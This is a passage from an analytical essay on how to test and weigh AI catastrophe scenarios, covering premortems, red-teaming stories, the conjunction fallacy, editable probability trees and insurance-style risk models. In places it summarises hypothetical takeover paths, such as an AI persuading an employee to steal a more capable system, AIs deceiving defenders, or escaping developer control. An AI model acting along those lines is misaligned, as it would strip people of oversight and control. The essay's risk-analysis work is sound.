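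People may also focus too much on causes they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but it also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and it didn't change what they did to improve their results. An AI company that imagined a disaster caused by its own model might similarly write a lot about hackers and reckless competitors and very little about its own safety tests. An organiser could reduce this problem by asking for at least two causes that the company controls.

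People find it harder to be candid in public. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing about premortems for national security strategy, warned that the results, or just the news that a premortem had taken place, could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy. They also warned that participants could use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. Miller and Rosenblum had therefore run premortems quietly in a trusted group, without a written record. A public repository exposes the discussion to outsiders and keeps a written record of it. Organisers might get both candour and a public record by collecting reasons anonymously and then publishing the list.

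### Writing the opposite story

In the opposite-story test, the writer starts with the same people, technology and events as the catastrophe scenario but writes a version in which the catastrophe doesn't happen. The writer then compares how many strange decisions and coincidences each version needs. The writer chooses the ending first and finds out what it requires, rather than reversing a single assumption and seeing where the plot goes.

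*AI 2027* reports that the ending in which humans keep control was harder to write. This could mean that the story's assumptions lead towards disaster, or that people who have spent years thinking about disasters are better at writing them. A team of sceptics should write the happy ending before anyone concludes that it is difficult.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, showed 53 students a plan in which their university told them to change their email passwords within five days because of a possible security breach. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than students who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. Imagining success made no detectable difference compared with the unrelated task. The groups averaged fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but it is a reason not to assume that a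 happy story cancels out the influence of a frightening one.

AI Futures Project uses a version of this test, which it calls "scenario scrutiny", when it asks for a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better. In an example from its own work, the group wanted to write a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder. While writing it, the team realised that a robust agreement would be much harder if neither country could check what the other was doing, and that much of the technology for checking didn't exist. So they added a crash programme to develop it, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to speed up COVID-19 vaccines.

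A sudden government programme that arrives just in time would look contrived to save the plot in a prediction, but it is legitimate in a recommendation, because the writers are proposing that the government start one. The team says this discovery changed its policy priorities. Red-teamers should still ask whether the technology could be ready by the date in the story, since a government can't guarantee that an invention will work.

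The group also asks whether the world in a scenario is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If China would benefit from secretly breaking the pause, the writer has to explain why it doesn't. A commenter on AI Futures Project's blog objected that leaders often act out of ego or on a whim, citing Donald Trump's tariffs. One author agreed that the world isn't really in equilibrium, but still counted it against a plan if it works only when a major actor acts against its incentives. A writer could rely on a president acting irrationally, but would need to argue that he would do the specific thing the scenario requires.

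That reply seems right for plans, which should work even if leaders behave sensibly. But it doesn't fully answer the objection for catastrophe stories, since a leader's irrational decision may be what causes the catastrophe. Red-teamers who reject every such decision will underestimate how plausible disasters are.

Another commenter thought that scenarios often take for granted who has the authority to decide, who can overrule them, and who will obey without enforcement. If nobody has the authority to pause development, a story about a pause doesn't test the policy. Role-play can expose these assumptions quickly, because a player who gives an order has to find someone to carry it out. A third reader asked what people should do with a proposal after scrutinising it, and whom the group was trying to reach. The answer was to publish it.

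Critics can now apply the group's test to *AI 2040: Plan A*, the policy scenario it has since published. In that story, the agreement between the United States and China survives only if each new administration decides to keep it. For such cases, the group suggests asking how far the writers had to contort their main story before the policy made a difference. It also accepts that a policy can pass the test and still be a bad idea.

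### What intelligence agencies have learned

Premortems and red teams are structured analytic techniques, set procedures that make analysts write down their reasoning and consider alternatives. American intelligence agencies adopted such techniques more widely after their failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. The agencies have used these methods far more than writers of AI scenarios have, but they have surprisingly little evidence about whether the methods work.

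Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce (2016) found in a RAND study that the agencies didn't systematically evaluate the techniques. In a small pilot, intelligence reports that used them generally covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than those that didn't, though this doesn't show that the reports were more accurate. People also tend to produce more possibilities in premortems.

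David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested whether training in analysis of competing hypotheses made intelligence analysts more accurate. Analysts using this technique list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. The analysts who were trained in it were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of untrained analysts. Averaging several analysts' answers and applying a statistical correction improved accuracy substantially.

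A scenario project can therefore reasonably use structured techniques to find neglected steps, but not to judge how likely the ending is. It may also matter who does the criticising. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than people assigned to play devil's advocate. Someone who doubts that AI could take over is probably more useful to a red team than a believer who has agreed to argue the other side.

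### What follows when a story survives or breaks

Suppose a scenario passes all of these tests. The argument from its survival to a conclusion about the world has four premises:

1. Capable people tried to find a step that would fail.
2. If there were such a step, they would probably have found it.
3. They didn't find one.
4. If each step could happen after the ones before it, the ending is possible.

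The first three premises support the claim that each step could happen, and the fourth leads from that claim to the conclusion that the ending is possible. Premise 2 is usually the weakest. It gets little support if the reviewers are five friends of the writer who spend an evening on the text, and much more if they are a hostile team with relevant expertise, especially one with some reward for success.

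Even if all four premises hold, a story that survives red-teaming can still be very unlikely. For example, a story in which a fair coin lands heads 50 times in a row would survive any red team, because each toss could land heads, but the chance of it happening is about one in a quadrillion.

If the red team finds a step that wouldn't happen, it has refuted only that path. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons doesn't count against a story about pathogens, and its conclusions don't cover methods that nobody on the team considered. A red team can refute many stories at once only if it finds a step that they all need. RAND's four requirements are an attempt to identify such steps. If every route to extinction requires an AI that can run without people, then evidence that AI will depend on human maintenance for 20 years counts against every extinction story set within that time, including stories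 nobody has written. Critics can respond by describing a route that doesn't need the step. They might argue, for example, that an AI wouldn't need extinction as an objective, because it could wipe out humanity as a side effect of some other project. The RAND team thinks this couldn't happen on the three pathways it studied, but other pathways may differ.

If people try to write a convincing catastrophe scenario and fail, that is some evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how good they are at finding catastrophes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a feasible route to catastrophe exists, and that a team would have a 30% chance of finding it if it does. Assume for simplicity that the team never accepts a route that wouldn't work. If the team finds nothing, the probability that a route exists falls to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. If the team would have had a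 90% chance of finding it, the probability falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

Nobody knows which of these teams is closer to a real one, but the torpedo experiment suggests a way to find out. Organisers could first give a red team the early facts of obscure past disasters and see whether it finds the causes. If the team misses most of them, its failure to imagine a future disaster shouldn't reassure anyone. Even if the team does well, a superintelligence might find routes to disaster that no human team could.

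The sceptic's best reply is that the writer can answer every objection by making the AI more capable. If a red team blocks the theft at the trading firm, the writer can make the AI better at deception, and if the red team then finds another defender, the writer can improve the AI again. After enough repairs, the AI can do anything, and no objection could count against the story. The Existential Risk Observatory comes close to conceding this. It says that calculations would do little to prove or disprove a story in which AI takes control by manipulating people, and that the argument depends on whether one finds a particular scenario plausible.

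Sceptics are right that no list of failed stories can refute the claim that some route to catastrophe exists, but the same is true of many correct claims. If a programmer says that a large program still contains a bug, ten searches that find nothing don't refute the claim, and it is usually correct. We believe it because other large programs have contained bugs, not because the programmer answers objections well. The claim that there is some unknown route to an AI catastrophe needs similar support from outside the story. Sceptics can also repair their objections endlessly, by adding another alert employee whenever the AI gets past the last one.

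The writer and the red team can agree on the terms before the red team starts, so that neither changes them midway. The writer states what the AI can do, when the story ends and which outcome counts as the catastrophe. The red team states who the defenders are and what they normally check. If the writer later needs a more capable AI to get past those checks, the original story has failed. The writer can still publish the new version as a fork, with the extra ability listed among its assumptions, and the red team can start again.

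## Why a more detailed story can seem likelier and be less likely

Two events together can't be more probable than either one alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B), because every future where A and B both happen is also one where B happens. The rule holds whether or not the events are related.

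A scenario comes true only if all of its steps happen, so its probability falls quickly as it gets longer. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. A reader could find no step to object to, since each is much more likely than not. But the probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%.

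### What an edit does to the probability

Adding a detail to a scenario can lower its probability or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. The probability stays the same only if the rest of the story already guarantees the detail, as when a story about an escaped model adds that the model is stored on some computer.

Replacing one detail with another can raise or lower a story's probability. In the benefits scenario, the writer moved the minister's order from 2032 to 2041. The later date made it much more likely that the experienced caseworkers had left, but it also required that no minister give such an order for nine more years.

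People who critique a scenario's realism often ask why nobody noticed or intervened, and the easiest answer is to add an explanation, such as the fire that destroys the agency's manuals. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agency can't go back to its old procedure, for whatever reason. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a fire, and a 60% chance that the agency can't go back if the fire happens. Readers may find the ending believable because it is more likely than not once the manuals have burned. But the probability that both the fire and the ending happen is only 0.6%, less than a third of the 2% probability that the ending happens for any reason.

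A group that keeps revising until nobody objects can therefore produce a text that is more believable than its first draft but less probable. A writer can avoid this by answering critics with a deletion or a likelier detail, but deleting details makes a scenario harder to test. If *AI 2027* said only that Chinese agents steal the model, and left out the 25 servers and the transfer speeds, the theft would be more probable, but a security engineer would have nothing to check.

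An added detail can also be a good reason to think the simpler event is more likely than before. A reader who believed that nobody could copy such a large file unnoticed might learn from the story that thieves could spread the transfer over many servers. That reader should now consider theft more likely, even though theft by this exact method is less likely than theft in general.

### Why the added detail is convincing

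In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller", an error called the conjunction fallacy. The longer description sounds more like Linda, and people seem to judge its probability by how well it fits her.

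Other problems in the same paper are more like scenarios, because the added detail is a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man chosen at random from a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When another version asked about one man's heart attack and a second, unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks apparently caused much of the mistake.

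Adding a motive can also make a story seem likelier. Students ranked possible findings of a police investigation into an importer with a conviction for smuggling. When one possible finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as likelier than his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely on its own, and doesn't immediately come to mind. A writer who has to answer a realism critique looks for explanations with the same qualities.

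Professional forecasters made similar judgements. In July 1982, the researchers questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.)

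The same forecasters gave an average probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to such a fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 students, the estimated probability was 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% for an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is once the cause has happened, and that this higher number raises their estimate that both will happen. Readers of the benefits scenario could make the same mistake with the fire if they notice the 60% and forget the 1%.

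One objection is that people who see both statements about Linda may misread "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist." Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this can't explain the Polish result, because each forecaster saw only one of the two statements. He concludes that readers should count the details a futurist has added to a prediction.

But that design allows another defence of the forecasters. The second group may have learned from the mention of Poland about a route to a diplomatic break that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the first group's number was too low, and the second group may not have made a mistake. This defence seems reasonable, and it is also the best argument for writing scenarios. It doesn't apply to the heart-attack question, because each student compared the two statements directly.

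An experiment with dice left out the word "and". People chose which of several sequences of red and green to bet on, for a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was another with a green roll added at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. Yet when the bet was hypothetical, 62% of people chose the longer sequence, which had a more typical mix of colours. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 88 other students an argument for each choice, 76% picked the correct argument. People can apply the rule when someone points it out, though a similar argument worked much less well in the Linda problem.

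The wording of a question also affects how often people make this mistake. When the researchers asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued from results like this that many supposed biases disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's research programme but much less with his attempt to discredit the earlier findings.

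Later experiments support a middle position. Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman, who had been on different sides of the dispute, ran a joint study in 2001 with Barbara Mellers as a neutral arbiter. They found that asking for frequencies didn't reliably remove the effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated and extended that study in 2021 and reached a similar conclusion. Reviewers of a scenario could still use the frequency wording, since it takes no extra work. They could imagine 1,000 futures that start from today and estimate in how many the model escapes, and in how many of those the government fails to respond.

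### Imagining an event and listing its causes

A story may also make an event seem likelier just by getting people to picture it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, though the two groups' predictions of the team's record didn't differ.

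Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no difference. If the same is true of AI scenarios, a careful causal account might raise readers' estimates no more than a vivid picture of the ending would. The experiments were small, and one of the two football measures showed no effect, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a long text about an unfamiliar technology.

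Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. Students given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. Readers who struggle to picture a catastrophe may therefore come to think it less likely.

Listing the ways an event could happen has a related effect, which psychologists call unpacking. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Their experiments confirmed that people judge an event more probable when its description lists the ways it could happen, and less probable when the description lists the ways the alternative could happen.

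In one experiment, 196 Stanford students wrote down the last digit of their phone number and estimated the percentage of American married couples with exactly that many children. The average estimates for the digits 0 to 9 added up to 199%, although no couple can be in two of these groups. The students probably thought about the number in front of them and neglected the other nine. A writer who asks separately about the likelihood of an AI that steals money, one that persuades a president and one that builds a weapon could get a similarly inflated total.

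Steven Sloman and colleagues found an exception in 2004. Unpacking an event into typical examples had no effect on its judged probability, while unpacking it into unusual examples lowered it. Someone who explains the risk from AI by listing swarms of tiny robots and mind control may therefore make readers think a catastrophe is less likely than they had thought.

### More scenarios, better or worse judgement

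Writing several scenarios can make people overestimate how likely they are, even though it seems like a good way to avoid relying too much on one. Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts' predictions for about two decades, had experts imagine many possible futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results for Econlib (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the different outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. After it, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, so their forecasts became less accurate.

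Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big theory, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better. Yet the exercise did the most harm to foxes who specialised in the subject, who made the largest errors, according to Econlib. They could see how each scenario might happen, whereas the hedgehogs dismissed the strange ones.

Scaling the numbers to add up to 100% wouldn't necessarily correct the distortion. Suppose an expert gives an 80% chance that Canada stays together, 15% that only Quebec leaves, and 5% that the whole country breaks up. After a day spent on scenarios, the expert's numbers are 78%, 45% and 35%, a total of 158%. Dividing each by 1.58 gives about 49%, 28% and 22%. These numbers are coherent, but the expert's estimate that Canada stays together has fallen by about 30 percentage points without any new information about Canada.

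Experts who look back at history face a similar trade-off. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that many experts could surprise themselves by working through how events might have gone differently. But the more effort they put in, the more they risked assigning too much probability to too many alternatives.

Paul Schoemaker reached a more favourable conclusion in 1993, in experiments with management students. People who give a range for an uncertain number, such as next year's sales, usually make it too narrow. Students who worked through several contrasting scenarios widened their ranges. He argued that one bias offsets another, because a detailed story makes a neglected possibility seem likelier and so counteracts overconfidence.

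Tetlock's and Schoemaker's results are compatible. Scenarios seem to make people assign more probability to outcomes they had neglected, which improves the forecasts of someone who was 99% sure of one future but worsens those of a well-calibrated forecaster. A critic who is certain that AI will never escape control may therefore gain more from reading five catastrophe stories than a researcher who has thought about the subject for years. The contrast between Schoemaker's scenarios also matters, because five stories that all end in an AI takeover would give readers reasons to expect only that outcome.

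Less than an hour of training seems to help forecasters. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that the forecasters learned either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, and that the scenario course taught them to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. The courses covered much else, so the improvement can't all be attributed to that check.

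### The stories nobody writes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described another way stories distort judgements of probability, which he called good-story bias. People learn what seems realistic partly from films and novels, which leave out outcomes that make poor plots. His example was sudden human extinction, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace humanity. This may be much more probable than heroes fighting off an army of robots, but films rarely show it. He concluded that people who suspect this bias in themselves should give more probability to boring outcomes and less to dramatic ones.

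This correction moves probability from exciting catastrophes to dull ones. Bostrom thought it might raise the estimate of total risk, because the dull ones include extinctions that nobody has time to resist. It could also lower the estimate if many of the neglected outcomes are harmless, such as a decade in which AI companies lose money but there is no catastrophe.

Open criticism does little to correct good-story bias, because critics can only assess the realism of stories that someone has written. An organiser could assign some dull endings at random. One writer might have to describe a takeover with no villain and no moment of discovery, and another an AI project that fails for ordinary commercial reasons.

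### One path and a class of paths

The conjunction rule implies that any catastrophe scenario with enough detail is almost certainly false. The best defence of such a scenario is that its writers offer it as one example from a large class of paths to the same result, which can be much likelier than any single path. If there are twenty such paths, no two of which can both happen, and each has a probability of 0.5%, then the probability that one of them happens is 20 × 0.5%, or 10%. This total is consistent with each of the twenty stories being 99.5% likely to be false.

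A chess game between a grandmaster and a beginner is an extreme example. The grandmaster will almost certainly win, but anyone who tries to predict the next forty moves will almost certainly be wrong. The beginner's defeat is likely even though each particular sequence of moves leading to it is improbable.

Tversky and Kahneman support part of this defence in the passage where they warn against using scenarios to estimate probabilities. They say scenarios favour outcomes that follow from a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A reader of *AI 2027* could therefore overestimate the chance of that particular story but underestimate the chance that people lose control of AI in some way.

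But the writers have to show that the other paths exist and are as probable as they claim. We have no record of superintelligent AI comparable to the many recorded chess games between strong and weak players. The paths must also exclude each other, or adding their probabilities will count some futures twice. For example, an AI could steal money and deceive a president in the same future.

Paths can also share a doubtful premise. Suppose all twenty require an AI with goals that its developers didn't intend, and the 0.5% estimate for each is based on a 50% chance of such an AI. A reader who thinks the chance is 5% should reduce each path to 0.05% and the total to 1%. Debating that premise would then matter more than any number of repairs to the individual plots. The class of paths is largest, and the defence strongest, when the paths have as little in common as possible.

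### When multiplication misleads

Gary Marcus, a named reviewer of *AI 2027* who had read only a little of the story in draft, used the conjunction rule to criticize it after it came out. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he compares its appeal to that of the Linda problem. He says people love vivid scenarios and are bad at estimating how likely they are.

Marcus calls the story "a house of improbable longshots." He supposes, generously in his view, that it needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance that all eight happen is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

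This calculation is fair for eight independent events, but the events in the story depend on each other. An AI that had become excellent at AI research would make several of the later developments much more likely. Suppose that the first event has a 5% chance, and that each of the other seven has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all eight is then 0.05 × 0.6⁷, or about 0.14%, which is roughly 36 million times higher than if they were independent.

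Marcus also says that if any of the longshots fails to arrive on time, the whole timeline moves back. But a delay wouldn't rule out a takeover. The chance that AI takes over exactly as described by 2035 could be negligible, as he argues, while the chance that it takes over by some route in a later decade is much higher. His calculation is a good reason not to believe the story's details, but it doesn't measure the overall risk well.

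Even people who accept that the steps depend on each other can still underestimate the overall probability. If the evidence supports 90% for each of ten steps but someone cautiously says 80%, the product is 11% instead of 35%. Yudkowsky calls this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. People list many stages, fail to imagine how different the world would be once the early ones had happened, and forget the other routes to the same ending.

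The number of steps also depends on who divides up the story. Suppose a critic puts the chance that a company won't notice a theft at 90%. If the critic splits this into "the software raises no alarm" and "no engineer reads the log" and gives each 90%, the estimate falls to 81%, although nothing about the company has changed. Splitting one route to a catastrophe into more steps therefore tends to lower the total estimate, whereas splitting the catastrophe into more routes tends to raise it, as the phone-number experiment suggests.

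Multiplication still gives the correct probability for a path if each step's probability is correct given the earlier steps. The product can also be too high, as when overconfident writers say 90% where the evidence supports 80%. Someone who thinks a result is too low should therefore say which step deserves a higher number or which route is missing. Otherwise people could use the same complaint to dismiss any calculation with an unwelcome answer. Estimating the whole risk before dividing it up also helps. If the direct estimate is 20% and the product is 1%, at least one of them needs to change.

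### A tree that people can edit

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp built a website that handles these calculations with an editable probability tree. The user chooses a danger, such as an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. The tree first separates futures in which AI contributes to the danger from those in which it doesn't. It then divides the AI futures by whether most of the danger comes from one AI or several. It divides the single-AI futures by whether that AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing and, if so, whether it expects the danger to occur.

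Suppose a user gives a 60% chance to a future in which AI contributes to the danger, and thinks that one AI and several AIs are equally likely to be the main source. The user gives a 20% chance of catastrophe in the first case, 10% in the second, and 2% if AI doesn't contribute:

| Branch | Calculation | Probability of this branch and a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributes, mainly one system | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 6% |
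| AI contributes, mainly several systems | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 3% |
| AI doesn't contribute | 0.4 × 0.02 | 0.8% |
| Any of these | 6% + 3% + 0.8% | 9.8% |

Every row except the last joins its conditions with "and", so the user multiplies the probabilities. The last row joins the branches with "or", and the user adds their probabilities because the branches exclude each other. A prose scenario usually describes only one route through such a tree.

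The tree also makes it easier to see how an added detail affects the probabilities. If an editor divides the first branch into an AI that expects the catastrophe and an AI that causes it by mistake, the two new branches have to share the existing 6%, perhaps as 4% and 2%. The total changes only if the editor has a reason to change it. The site also lets users set a probability higher up the tree and ignore the numbers below it, so they can compare their direct estimate with the total from the smaller branches. If that total is much higher, they may have found a neglected danger, or the unpacking effect may have inflated it.

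While building the tree, the team considered powerful AIs that were otherwise aligned but made disastrous mistakes. Its members hadn't thought much about such cases before, and afterward they judged them significantly more likely. They may have found a risk they had underestimated. But Carroll's students also thought an election result more likely after imagining it, so the team's change of mind doesn't by itself show that the new estimate is better.

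The tree can't correct for bad numbers or badly chosen branches. Its reset button sets every value to 50%, which makes the overall chance of catastrophe 50% before the user enters any estimates, and people often stay too close to the number they start from. Some early readers objected that the tree had no branches for how hard alignment is, how fast AI will improve, or whether governments will agree to a ban. The team replied that some parts of a structure meant for everyone will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. A reader who thinks everything depends on a ban can still use the tree, but has to factor the chance of a ban into several other numbers, so other people can't see what chance the reader assumed.

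## What scenarios can say about events that have never happened

An insurer can estimate how likely a house fire is from the base rate, which is the number of past fires per house per year. The insurer also knows most of the ways a fire can start. Nobody has either kind of knowledge about an AI catastrophe. The existing scenarios may leave out the path that matters, and there is no record of how often the paths they describe lead to disaster.

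The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is a poor basis for estimating the chance of one. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that hasn't happened in n years has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening next year. That chance is 1/72, or about 1.4%, if we count the 70 years since the 1956 workshop that launched AI research, but 1/6, or about 17%, if we count only the four or so years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The formula also treats every year as a similar trial, but the AI systems of 1970 couldn't have caused a catastrophe. For human extinction, any record we can consult will show no past cases, because nobody would be left to record one.

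### Looking for the missing scenarios

One way to look for missing scenarios is to divide all possible catastrophes into categories and see which categories have no scenario. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto, did this for "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans. They wanted an answer for people who hear that AI could cause extinction and ask "But how?" Their paper, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sorts these events by who intended to kill and gives one story for each of five categories.

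| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and outcompete humans. Solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. |
| States | Governments program drone fleets to strike back automatically. Small clashes escalate into a world war. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One releases a pathogen and tries to bargain with its private vaccine. |
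| Individuals | People who want humanity to end rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works. |
| AI | A social media AI gets an employee to steal a more capable system for it. The two take over, and eventually use humans as raw material. |

Every omnicide belongs in at least one of these categories, but that doesn't show that anyone has thought of the main paths within each. Sorting by intent is useful because intent affects which preventive measures work. A treaty against automatic retaliation, for example, would do nothing about a few people rehearsing an attack. The taxonomy can also show what a collection of scenarios neglects. The "race" ending of *AI 2027* belongs in the AI category, and a collection of similar stories would leave the other four empty.

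If a scenario fits several categories, Critch and Tsimerman put it in the earliest one. A war that a state starts and a hostile AI finishes goes under states, so counting the stories in each category would understate the role of AI's own intentions. They leave out extinction through falling birth rates, which they consider less abrupt and so arguably less urgent. The "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027* fits none of the categories because people survive it. Critch and Tsimerman give no probabilities, so the five stories don't show which category deserves the most attention.

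Gathering what people have already written can also improve coverage. *Solving the Right Problem*, by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, is a systematic review of threat models for existential catastrophe. The team searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, and asked researchers to submit anything the search had missed, including blog posts and book chapters. The review includes only documents that develop a causal account of how AI could lead to such a catastrophe, or a way of classifying such accounts.

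The team preregistered its rules for including documents, which makes it harder to exclude an awkward threat model later. Outsiders can suggest additions, but the team decides what qualifies. In May 2026 it was still collecting documents.

A review can't include a threat model that nobody has written down, but it could estimate how many written ones it has missed by checking how much two searches overlap. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. Suppose the database search finds 40 threat models and the submissions contain 30, with 20 appearing in both. The submissions then include half of what the databases found. If they also include half of all written threat models, there are 60 in total, and the team has missed about ten because it has found 50. This estimate would be too low if both searches mostly reach the same circle of authors, because the overlap would then be larger than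 chance would produce.

### Pairing writers with underwriters

Insurers already analyse some events that have never happened. The US government's terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a similar exercise for advanced AI, which would be repeated indefinitely and would estimate probabilities as well as losses.

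They want to counteract the tendency to assume that nothing worse can happen than what has happened before. They divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Each round of the process adds one more to the imagined ones:

1. Writers produce a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimate how likely it is over a given period and how much damage it would do.
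3. The underwriters also follow real events and update their estimates for catastrophes that have already happened.
4. The organisers combine these figures into an estimate of the total risk from observed and imagined catastrophes.
5. They publish the story and the figures, and the writers begin another story.

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it in the New York subway. Carpenter and colleagues think such stories are most useful when they contain at least one step where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. In the subway story, the authorities could watch for people asking an AI for this kind of help, then check laboratories for the materials. A red team similarly looks for someone who would stop the plot, but here the aim is to find a defence worth building.

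The mathematical model comes from insurance. For each type of catastrophe, it represents the running total of gains and losses as

X(t) = αt + σw(t) − (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t))

Here αt is a steady trend, σw(t) is small random variation, N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and each Z is the damage from one of them. The process ignores the gradual part and deals only with the sudden losses. If one type of catastrophe happens on average λ times a year and does an average of ξ in damage, the expected loss is λξ a year. For a type that has already occurred, analysts can estimate λ by dividing the number of events by the number of years, and ξ by averaging the damage. For an imagined type, underwriters supply both numbers.

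Carpenter and colleagues compare this process with that of an analyst who doesn't use scenarios and notices only a fraction π of each imagined risk. This analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ. Suppose the underwriters think a $200 billion catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $2 billion a year. An analyst with a π of 0.25 counts only $0.5 billion of it, so the estimate is $1.5 billion too low.

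The formula measures how far the analyst is from the underwriters, not from the truth, so it doesn't by itself support the paper's claim that the scenario-writing process produces "better calibrated" risk estimates. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors about damage average out to zero, and that an analyst without scenarios can't do better than they do.

Suppose instead that the true chance is 0.2% a year and a vivid story made the underwriters overestimate it fivefold. The true expected loss is $0.4 billion a year. The underwriters' estimate is $1.6 billion too high, while that of the analyst who ignored most of the risk is only $0.1 billion too high. Underwriters could easily make this mistake, since Tetlock's experts, after imagining scenarios for events that didn't happen, gave those events higher probabilities.

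Carpenter and colleagues admit that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, their estimates may be so inflated that an analyst who ignores the story does better. They propose separating the two groups, so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a frightening story and give it a low probability. In this version of the model, the underwriters' errors get smaller as the imagined catastrophe gets larger. The paper gives no evidence for this, and the opposite seems at least as plausible, because underwriters have the least experience with the largest disasters.

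The detail in the stories causes a separate problem. An insurer needs to know where the Atlanta bomb explodes to work out which of its customers would make claims. But the chance of a bomb at that corner at that minute is practically zero, by the conjunction rule, and is a poor measure of the danger to American cities. The government avoided this problem by asking only about losses. Carpenter and colleagues also ask for a probability, so someone has to decide how similar another attack would have to be to count as the same event.

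The formulas leave it unclear how to combine related stories, since one adds up the expected losses from every round and another divides that total by the number of rounds. Suppose the underwriters assess ten stories about subway attacks and give each a 0.1% chance. Adding the chances gives 1%, which is right if the stories describe different attacks, but if they are ten estimates of the same risk, the right figure is the average, 0.1%.

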